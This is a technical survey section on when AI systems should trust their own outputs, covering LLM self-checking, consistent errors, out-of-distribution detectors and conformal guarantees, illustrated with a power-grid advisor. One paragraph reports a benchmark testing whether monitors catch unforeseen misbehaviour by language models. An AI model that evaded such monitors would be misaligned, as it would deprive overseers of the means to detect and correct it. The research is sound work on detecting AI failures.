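Self-checking means asking the model whether the answer it has just given is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" rather than "False", and computing it requires one more pass through the model. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* on five small open models, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

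The study compared self-checking with two scores based on token likelihood. One averages over the length of the answer and the other uses the total. The results for Qwen-7B, the model that gained most, were:

| Error rate of Qwen-7B | Average likelihood | Self-check | Total likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 80% coverage | 0.369 | 0.271 | 0.235 |
| ARC-Challenge, 50% coverage | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
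| TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| TruthfulQA, 50% coverage | 0.392 | 0.351 | 0.257 |

On ARC-Challenge, with the error rate limited to 10%, self-checking raised coverage to 46.3%, compared with 0.9% for average likelihood. On TruthfulQA, coverage at that limit stayed below 1%. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when checking its own answer, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

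Total likelihood had lower error rates than self-checking in three of the four rows and needs no second pass. The comparison isn't quite fair, because total likelihood also selects its own answers, while self-checking judges those chosen by average likelihood. Some of total likelihood's advantage may come from selecting better answers. Self-checking ranked answers better on ARC-Challenge, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.753, but total likelihood did better on TruthfulQA, with 0.742 against 0.667.

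Other models gained less or got worse. TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.562 to 0.363 with self-checking, so its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. For a smaller Qwen model, changing the wording of the check lowered its AUROC from 0.620 to 0.548. Phalod also found cases where self-checking improved the ranking but worsened calibration. A designer would need to test self-checking on the advisor's own task before relying on it.

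A model can also assess itself before it answers. In the study by Yang and colleagues described earlier, models chose between solving a problem and delegating it. Without special training, every model tested, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more of the 490 maths problems than it answered correctly. Training with rewards for correct choices raised the small Qwen model's rate of correct choices to 87.8%, from the 79.0% it had reached by imitating a stronger model's explanations.

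Yang and colleagues compared the trained choice with other scores using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to solving and delegating. The trained choice reached 0.80, agreement across five sampled answers 0.78, the lowest token probability in a single answer 0.76, and semantic entropy 0.75. Choosing before answering avoids writing an answer that the system will discard. But for an advisor that writes an answer anyway, the lowest token probability is almost as good and takes no extra computation.

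The training did improve how the small model chose which problems to delegate. When it passed 73 problems to a much larger model, overall accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, while passing on the same number at random gave 72%. However, the main tests counted a maths problem as solvable if any of five attempts was right. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard 83% of the time, but an operator who receives one recommendation would get a wrong one 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that the method also worked when they judged it on single attempts, which is closer to what an operator needs.

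### Errors that are confident and consistent

A language model that learned the wrong rating for a transformer from an outdated manual may give that rating in every sample, assign it a high probability and confirm it when asked to check. It would respond the same way about a transformer whose rating it learned correctly, so no score calculated from its output can distinguish the wrong rating from the correct one.

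Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects the main scores. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions were:

| Score | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
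| Self-check | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Same probe plus a second model's | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The decline for semantic entropy follows largely from its definition, since an error that is the same in every sample has almost no entropy. The declines in the other rows are more informative because those scores don't depend on repeated samples. Even the probe lost much of its accuracy, which suggests the model's internal activity is also similar for consistent errors and right answers.

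In Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

Long answers create another kind of consistent error, because once a model has written a false claim, it continues as if the claim were true. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on the false claims that followed than on the first one, even though there were nearly four times as many later claims.

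Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger reference model to explain why detecting some errors requires information from outside the model. Let δ be the log of the model's probability for a token minus the log of the reference model's probability for it. The average of δ² equals the square of δ's mean plus δ's variance. The model's own entropy affects only the mean, so a score based on the model's probabilities can't measure the variance. The reference model can also be wrong.

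Local vocabulary is a particular risk for advisors used in workplaces. A control room might use "normal" for one switch setting, while a language model applies the everyday meaning every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on definitions the model hadn't received. Disagreement across ten samples and stated confidence both had an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the questions gave common words a new meaning, the figures fell to 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence.

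Held-out cases can show how common confident errors are, but not which recommendations are wrong. The grid advisor's 500 highest-rated cases all have the same score, and 10 of those recommendations are wrong. That is a selective risk of 2%, and a designer who wanted 1% would find that no threshold achieves it.

A second model can identify some of these errors, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Adding a probe of a second model raised the AUROC in the table from 0.73 to 0.83, but required running both models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that disagreement between models flagged wrong answers that one model gave consistently across samples. But a second model is unlikely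 to help with the control room's meaning of "normal" unless someone gives it the definition.

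## How can it tell that a case is unlike anything it has learned from?

A confidence threshold set on records of mild winters may not work in an ice storm, because the grid advisor's confidence can stay high on cases unlike any in those records. The advisor therefore needs another way to recognise these out-of-distribution cases.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such a network assigns almost full confidence to one answer if its input grows large enough in almost any direction.

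A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the raw score it gives each answer changes linearly with the input. If someone multiplies every reading in a case by a growing factor, the case eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the answer whose raw score rises fastest gets further ahead of the others. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between raw scores, so the network's confidence in that answer approaches 100%.

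Suppose the advisor's raw score for "act" is 2 higher than for "wait", which gives a confidence of 88%. A faulty converter then doubles every reading. If the gap between the two scores doubles too, confidence rises to 98%. Another doubling raises it to 99.97%, so the case passes almost any confidence threshold even though the readings are four times their true size. The network has extended its last straight line, much as the fitted line did beyond x = 10.

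Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because dividing an ever-growing gap by a constant only delays the rise in confidence. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values can't. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until four image classifiers were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Each normally trained network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

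Training can reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues trained a network to give low confidence on noise images, it became much better at separating familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers (AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.981). But it got no better at detecting photographs of unfamiliar objects (0.856 before and 0.852 after). *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network itself and proves that this class dominates the others far from the data.

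### The main detectors

A detector gives each case a score, and the designer usually sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass. Researchers then report the share of unfamiliar cases that also pass, called FPR95, which should be low. They also report AUROC, which here means the probability that a random familiar case scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

A classifier's highest class probability can be used to detect unfamiliar cases as well as to measure confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but real digits usually scored higher, so the AUROC was 0.90. Detection was less accurate when the unfamiliar cases resembled the familiar ones. For a network trained to label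 parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

Energy scores use information that probabilities discard. Raw scores of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as raw scores of 7 and 1, because the gap is 6 in both cases. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the overall size by calculating

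negative energy = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K),

where f₁ to f_K are the raw scores for the K possible answers. The result is about 10 for the first pair and 7 for the second, and the advisor declines when it is low. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR95 fell from 51% to 33%, with no retraining. Scaling up the input can defeat this score as well, because the largest raw score can also grow without limit.

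Other detectors measure distance inside the network. They use features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, which tend to be similar for similar cases. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score for a new case x is

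M(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the case's features and μ_c is the average for class c. This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix adjusts for normal variation. If features vary independently, a deviation of 3 in one that normally varies by 0.5 adds 36 to the squared distance, while a deviation of 10 in one that varies by 5 adds only 4.

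The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test of this assumption. Their method scales every feature vector to length 1, finds the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest training case (the 50th, in the experiment below), and flags the case if that distance is too large. They compared the four scores on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

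| Share of unfamiliar images that pass (FPR95) | House numbers | Photographs of places | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| Energy | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the four on house numbers and the worst on places, so a designer who tested it only on house numbers would badly overestimate it.

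An advisor could use a density model, which learns how likely each input is, and decline when the likelihood is low. But such a model can rate unfamiliar inputs as likelier than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained one on photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, while house numbers, which the model had never trained on, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of density model showed the same pattern. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not rate the photographs as likelier.

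For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to how much the images vary. As an analogy, suppose 100 independent sensors each vary around an average in a bell curve. The most likely single record has every sensor at its average, but working sensors never produce that record because some are always above average and others below. If a fault froze them all at their averages, a perfect density model would rate the resulting record as more likely than any from working sensors.

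Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these failures come from measuring the wrong thing. A case on the boundary between "act" and "wait" is uncertain but may be familiar, and a case can have unusual features without coming from a different source. The researchers also found that using larger models, adding data and combining the two kinds of score don't remove the mismatch. A designer can still use these scores, but only as rough evidence of unfamiliarity.

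### Inputs, kinds of case and outcomes

Conditions can change in several ways, and a detector may catch only some of them. In a hot summer, the grid advisor may receive higher temperatures than any in its records, while lines still fail for the same reasons. This change in inputs is called covariate shift. A cyberattack that opens circuit breakers would be a new kind of case, for which neither "act" nor "wait" may be a sensible answer. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical imaging, cites earlier work on 3D scans that similarly distinguished new scanners, unseen diseases and scans of a different organ.

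The relation between input and outcome can also change. Suppose a line at 85% load used to hold on 95 of every 100 evenings, but corrosion has weakened it and it now holds on only 60. The load, forecast and temperature readings are the same as before, so the advisor still recommends "wait" with 95% confidence, but it is wrong 40% of the time.

No detector that uses only these inputs can detect the corrosion. Its score depends only on the input, so if the same inputs arrive as often as before, it flags the same share of cases. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that AUROC depends only on how the two sets of inputs are distributed. When the distributions are identical, AUROC is exactly 0.5 for every possible score.

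Finding the change requires either a new input, such as an inspection report, or a record of outcomes. If only 60 of the last 100 "wait" recommendations made at 95% confidence proved right, something has changed. In a control room, that record lacks the outcome of waiting whenever the controller rerouted power instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on the sequence of states and actions in a simulated moon landing, where earlier actions affect later readings. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but the best detector of changed dynamics had a trade-off involving delay. A late warning may be useless in a control room.

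The control room's special meaning of "normal" creates the same problem for a language model, because the text looks ordinary even though the right answer has changed.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A detector that correctly identifies unfamiliar cases can still decline the wrong ones. Suppose the grid advisor meets 1,000 cases during a heatwave, just after engineers have connected a new type of battery:

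| Type of case | Cases | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | 700 | 679 | 21 |
| Familiar, ambiguous | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar, heatwave | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar, new battery | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The heatwave cases are unlike the records, but the advisor is still right in 90% of them because the lines behave as they always have. Using the earlier losses of 10 for an error and 1.7 for declining, the policies compare as follows:

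| Policy | Wrong recommendations withheld | Right recommendations withheld | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 0 | 0 | 960 |
| Decline every unfamiliar case | 30 | 120 | 915 |
| Decline ambiguous cases | 45 | 105 | 765 |
| Decline ambiguous and battery cases | 63 | 117 | 636 |

Declining every unfamiliar case withholds four right recommendations for each wrong one, and is barely better than never declining. The last policy withholds slightly fewer right recommendations and more than twice as many wrong ones. (As before, declining is less useful if the new batteries confuse the controller too.)

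*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that a monitor should flag cases the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. The right monitor then depends on the model, since two networks with the same training data can fail on different cases. Some tests of detectors don't separate unfamiliar cases from errors. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a widely used object-detection benchmark counts every detection in its unfamiliar images as incorrect, even if the model was trained to recognize the object.

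A case can also look familiar and still be one the model can't handle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal activity contains the features its answer relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks valid and the confidence score is high.

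### Combining the two signals

To make one decision, an advisor can estimate the total chance of error. Let u be the probability that a case is unfamiliar, e the chance of error if it is familiar, and e′ the chance of error if it isn't. Then

chance of error = (1 − u) × e + u × e′.

Suppose the chance that a case is unfamiliar, u, is 20%, and the error rate on familiar cases, e, is 5%. If the advisor is always wrong on unfamiliar cases, its overall chance of being right is 76%, below the earlier threshold of 83%, so it should decline. If it is wrong on only 10% of unfamiliar cases, as in the heatwave, its chance of being right is 94% and it should recommend. The decision depends heavily on the error rate on unfamiliar cases, e′, which can't be learned from the training data. A designer might estimate it by running the advisor on simulated heatwaves.

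Much of the research avoids this difficulty by defining unfamiliar cases as those whose true answer isn't on the model's list, so that any answer is wrong. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) uses this definition and groups unfamiliar cases with familiar ones that the model gets wrong. Its method, SIRC, combines a score for likely mistakes with a score for unfamiliarity. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) lets the designer set how much each kind of case matters. These methods suit an advisor that may meet new diseases or new kinds of equipment failure. They would overestimate the danger for an advisor that mostly meets new weather, and so make it decline too often.

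Data from actual use can help estimate u. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn the combined decision from familiar data alone. It describes a method that also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. A control room could collect such a mixture by saving its inputs, without anyone working out the right answers.

### What familiar data can't teach

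In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar cases can come close to the best possible detector, whatever unfamiliar cases arrive later. They proved that this is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap.

Suppose 10% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones have readings in the same range. Flagging every case in that range would wrongly flag the familiar ones, while passing them all would miss the unfamiliar ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, passing is better when unfamiliar cases make up less than a sixth of all cases, and flagging is better when the share is higher. The training data are the same either way, so an algorithm can't choose the better rule from those data alone.

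Removing the overlap isn't enough, because any finite set of records leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar case could lie in one of them, arbitrarily close to a known case. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain impossible even when the amount of data needed is allowed to vary from one situation to another. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar case lies more than some known minimum distance from all familiar ones. The detector then passes a new case only if it lies within that distance of a training case. It never passes an unfamiliar case, and it flags fewer familiar ones as records accumulate. This resembles the nearest-neighbour method with a fixed radius and follows the same logic as El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free selector.

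These results fit the pattern in the experiments, where detectors do best on cases that are clearly different. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when new images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A designer therefore has to decide which changes the advisor is likely to encounter and test for those.

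### Recent benchmarks

Researchers call cases from similar but unseen classes near-distribution, and cases with very different content far-distribution. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) classes CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 other kinds of object, as near and images of house numbers as far. When Sun and colleagues trained their network with a method that produces more compact features, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted as familiar an average of 11% of images from the five usual sets, but 39% of those from CIFAR-100.

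Near-distribution tests are also easy to get wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data, so the detector was right to treat it as familiar. Retraining without that class raised the AUROC to 0.911. The paper also checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that the usual way of building them causes this error.

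Another approach is to predict how accurate a model will be on a new set of cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared 10 prediction methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial image corruptions, but not for all real-world ones. A designer who tests an advisor by adding noise to its inputs may therefore get an overly favourable result.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a language model's training data, so it is hard even to establish which cases are unfamiliar to the model. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, infers unfamiliarity in closed models from a drop in performance. This method identifies difficult cases, but it can't show whether unfamiliar cases are difficult, because it already assumes that they are.

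*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling the monitors' training data. It tests whether monitors can flag kinds of misbehaviour in language models that the monitors' developers didn't foresee. The researchers trained their own monitors after removing every example of the tested failures from the training data. They then measured how many failures each monitor caught while raising few false alarms on safe, familiar conversations. They could not control the base model's original training data.

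Unfamiliar cases are easier to detect when an advisor has a narrow job, because its designer can define what is familiar. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments with LLaMA models in which further training on familiar text improved detection of unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) instead generated artificial examples of unfamiliar text and trained a small Llama model to put such text in a separate class. In its selective classification tests, where the unfamiliar text was close to the familiar text, this reduced errors more than the existing detection scores did. The artificial examples still have to resemble the unfamiliar cases the advisor later meets, and a designer can only generate the kinds that someone has thought of.

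## What do conformal methods guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee to almost any model, including an overconfident one. The basic version produces a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency. How often it does so is its containment rate. (Conformal papers call this "coverage", which is confusing because work on selective prediction uses that word for the share of cases answered.)

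### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard algorithm:

1. Divide the cases with known answers into two parts, and train the model on one part only.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits case x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability the model gives to y.
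3. Calculate the score of the true answer for each of the n cases in the other part, called the calibration cases.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target containment rate.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. The set therefore contains only "act" if the grid advisor gives "act" 85% and "wait" 15%, but contains both if it gives them 60% and 40%.

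The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. This is slightly weaker than assuming that the cases are independent draws from the same source. As *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the new case has no special status, so the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores, provided there are no ties. The set contains the true answer exactly when that score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

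The guarantee does not depend on how accurate the model is. A poor model gives true answers high scores, which raises the cut-off and makes the prediction sets larger. But the model must not be trained on the calibration cases, because it would fit them better than new cases and the cut-off would be too low. Very small calibration sets are useless. With eight cases, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

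The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a control room has only one. The actual containment rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 independent calibration cases, and by about 1 point with 999.

### From a set to a recommendation

An advisor can use a conformal prediction set to decide whether to recommend, doing so only when the set contains exactly one answer. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade) makes the same connection for problems with two options, where declining is equivalent to returning both.

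*Classification with Reject Option* interprets a set with both answers as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the score. If the score is one minus the predicted probability and the cut-off is 0.4, an answer needs a probability of at least 60%. A case split 55% to 45% then gets an empty set, even though it may be familiar, and an unfamiliar case gets a single answer if that answer's probability is near 100%. Empty sets are better evidence of novelty when the score measures distance from known cases. COMPOSER, a sepsis-prediction system discussed later, uses a conformal step to screen out unfamiliar patients.

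The larger problem is that the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the recommendations alone. Suppose the grid advisor produces sets for 1,000 cases and 900 of them contain the correct answer. 600 sets hold one answer, which the advisor recommends, and 400 hold both. A set with both answers always contains the correct one, so all 100 errors are among the 600 recommendations. Their error rate is 100 / 600, or 16.7%, instead of the 10% an operator might expect.

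*Classification with Reject Option* gives the general formula for two-option problems:

error rate of recommendations = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-answer sets.

Empty sets always miss, so they use up some of the permitted errors. If 50 of the 600 one-answer sets became empty and the total number of misses stayed at 100, the containment rate would still be 90%, and the other 50 misses would fall among 550 recommendations, for an error rate of 9.1%. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a more extreme example that also meets a 90% target: 90% of the sets contain both answers and the other 10% contain a single wrong answer, so every recommendation is wrong.

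Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that nobody should use conformal sets to select accurate predictions. *Classification with Reject Option* is more favourable, because a designer can estimate the error rate without knowing the true answers. The designer counts the empty and one-answer sets, calculates the error rate from those counts with a formula, and adjusts α until the estimate is acceptable. The formula is exact only if the system learns the true answer after every case. With a fixed calibration set it needs a correction, and the estimate is noisy when few sets hold one answer.

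The objection seems right for the two-option advisor described here. With a cut-off of 0.7, its set holds one answer exactly when the higher probability is above 70%, so the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold, chosen to meet a containment rate across all sets rather than an error rate among recommendations. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score designed to produce more one-answer sets at the same containment rate. If 200 of the 400 two-answer sets became single answers, the 100 misses would fall among 800 recommendations, and the error rate would drop to 12.5%, still above 10%.

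### Limiting errors among recommendations

A designer who wants to limit errors directly first has to choose what to count. The grid advisor with a threshold of 80%, which makes 40 errors in 800 recommendations, has several different error rates:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among all cases | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Wrong recommendations among those given | 40 / 800 | 5% |
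| Share of the model's wrong answers that reach the operator | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Conformal risk control extends the conformal argument from misses to any bounded loss that never rises as the advisor becomes stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the advisor gives a wrong recommendation and 0 otherwise, including when it declines. At each threshold, the designer adds up the losses on n held-out cases, adds 1 (the largest possible loss on the new case), and divides by n + 1. The designer chooses the most permissive threshold at which the result meets the target. For the grid advisor, never declining gives 101 / 1,001, or about 10.1%, and a threshold of 80% gives about 4.1%. With a target of 5%, the designer would choose the 80% threshold.

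Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure rejected that threshold for a 5% target because it limits the error rate among the recommendations given, with high probability. Conformal risk control limits wrong recommendations as a share of all cases, and only on average over possible held-out sets. A 5% limit therefore permits 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases, even if the advisor gives only 100 recommendations. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the error rate among recommendations is harder to control because its denominator, the number of recommendations, is random.

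Learn-then-Test can control that rate, using much the same logic as Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it keeps only the thresholds for which the held-out data reject that hypothesis. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this kind of test for selecting diagnoses. In their experiments on skin and tissue images, declining more cases eventually lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few cases remained to support a tight bound. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images of tissue than with 1,000.

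A third approach chooses which cases in a new batch get a recommendation. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives each case an e-value, a non-negative number whose product with the case's unknown loss averages at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence that the loss is small. For a batch of m cases and a target α, the system finds the largest k for which at least k cases have e-values of m / (αk) or more, and recommends on those k cases. With ten cases and a target of 10%, giving five recommendations requires five e-values of at least 20, while giving ten requires every e-value to be at least 10.

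This procedure limits the average loss per recommendation in a batch. The loss can be partial, such as how far a draft radiology report departs from an expert's. A batch without recommendations counts as zero, so if nine batches in ten contain no recommendations and the tenth contains a single wrong one, the average is 10% even though every recommendation was wrong. Bai and Jin note that the measure approaches the ordinary error rate among recommendations as batches grow. For a batch of one, it equals the error rate among all cases, including those without a recommendation. The procedure is therefore better suited to a radiology department with a long queue than to a control room where overloads arrive one at a time.

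*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas. It first chooses which cases to accept, then produces prediction sets with a risk guarantee for those cases. This helps when the operator can still use a short list of options.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Split conformal prediction requires scoring every possible answer, which is hard for a language model because it can phrase a right answer in many ways. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues avoided this problem by using a conformal method to choose when to decline. Their system samples several answers, has the model judge how similar they are, and says "I don't know" when agreement falls below a cut-off set by conformal risk control. They also needed an automatic way to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer, and proposed a conformal method to calibrate that comparison.

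An earlier conformal guarantee limits the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object that people can see whether the model answered, so they need to know how likely a given answer is to be right. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10% limit under the earlier guarantee, even though each answer people see has a 50% chance of being wrong.

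Xu and colleagues first choose the share of questions to answer, and then calculate a lower bound on accuracy among those answers:

bound = (share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered.

For the grid advisor at 80% coverage, multiplying the share of right answers kept (760 / 900) by the overall accuracy (90%) and dividing by the coverage gives about 95%, which is the accuracy observed on the held-out cases. The full version of this calculation includes small corrections for the number of calibration cases. The result is approximate because the proof uses the overall accuracy in the calibration data, which is an estimate, as the true accuracy. From the same counts, the stricter test described earlier could only guarantee an error rate below about 7.3%.

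The method also adjusts the model's confidence according to how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal representation of the question. Averaged across six datasets, 75.0% of the answers it gave were correct, the highest accuracy of the methods tested, but that error rate would still be too high for most advisors.

*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues) instead limits the chance that a false answer passes as true, the last quantity in the table above. That limit can also mislead an operator. Suppose half of a model's 1,000 answers are false, and the test passes 5% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The operator receives 25 false answers and 50 true ones, so a third of the answers received are false despite the 5% limit.

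An advisor may not need to decline altogether when only part of its answer is doubtful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to make an answer less specific until it meets a target probability of being correct. An advisor that is sure of a transformer's rating but not its last service date could give only the rating.

### Guarantees for groups

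A guarantee that holds on average can hide poor results for some groups. Mehrtens and colleagues imagine a skin-image system with a containment rate of 92% for white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and 62% for black patients. The overall rate still exceeds 90%. In their experiment with seven skin conditions, the containment rate was above target for ordinary moles and below target for every other condition, including melanoma.

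The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this takes much more data. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 10%, a designer needs at least 29 recommendations with no errors. If the designer splits the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among five groups, each group needs at least 44, and there may not be that many cases of a rare disease.

In a method published in July 2026, Salem and colleagues try to reduce this problem by arranging groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow categories. They set a confidence threshold for each group with a test like Geifman and El-Yaniv's and divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups. They call this test conformal risk control, but it gives a high-probability guarantee instead of an average one. A new question goes first to its narrowest group. If that group has no valid threshold,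 or the model's confidence is below the threshold, the question moves up to a broader group. The method calibrates the thresholds of broader groups on the questions that narrower groups left unanswered, which tend to be harder.

Salem and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% limit on errors among the answers given. They repeated the test 500 times with different random splits of the data:

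| Model | Trials over the limit, single threshold | Trials over the limit, hierarchy | Questions answered, single threshold | Questions answered, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 0% | 85% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 0% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 3% | 29% | 8% |

Qwen's error rate fell to 1.8%, below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many answers that the limit would have allowed. On a harder set of questions, some models declined to answer any of them. The groups were bands of difficulty defined by the model's own confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about groups such as patients of different ages. Zero breaches in 500 trials is also compatible with a true breach rate of about 0.6%.

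A tree also doesn't fit groups that overlap, such as older patients and patients with diabetes. Casacuberta and Kanade prove that, for two-option problems, one predictor can provide approximate guarantees for many overlapping groups. The designer still has to name the groups in advance, and the experiments used synthetic data.

### Why no guarantee covers every case

Making the groups ever smaller doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual case. Suppose the advisor's inputs are exact loads and temperatures, so the same combination almost never occurs twice. Any new case then lies in a region so small that the calibration data almost certainly contain nothing from it. The data would look the same whether "act" or "wait" was always right in that region.

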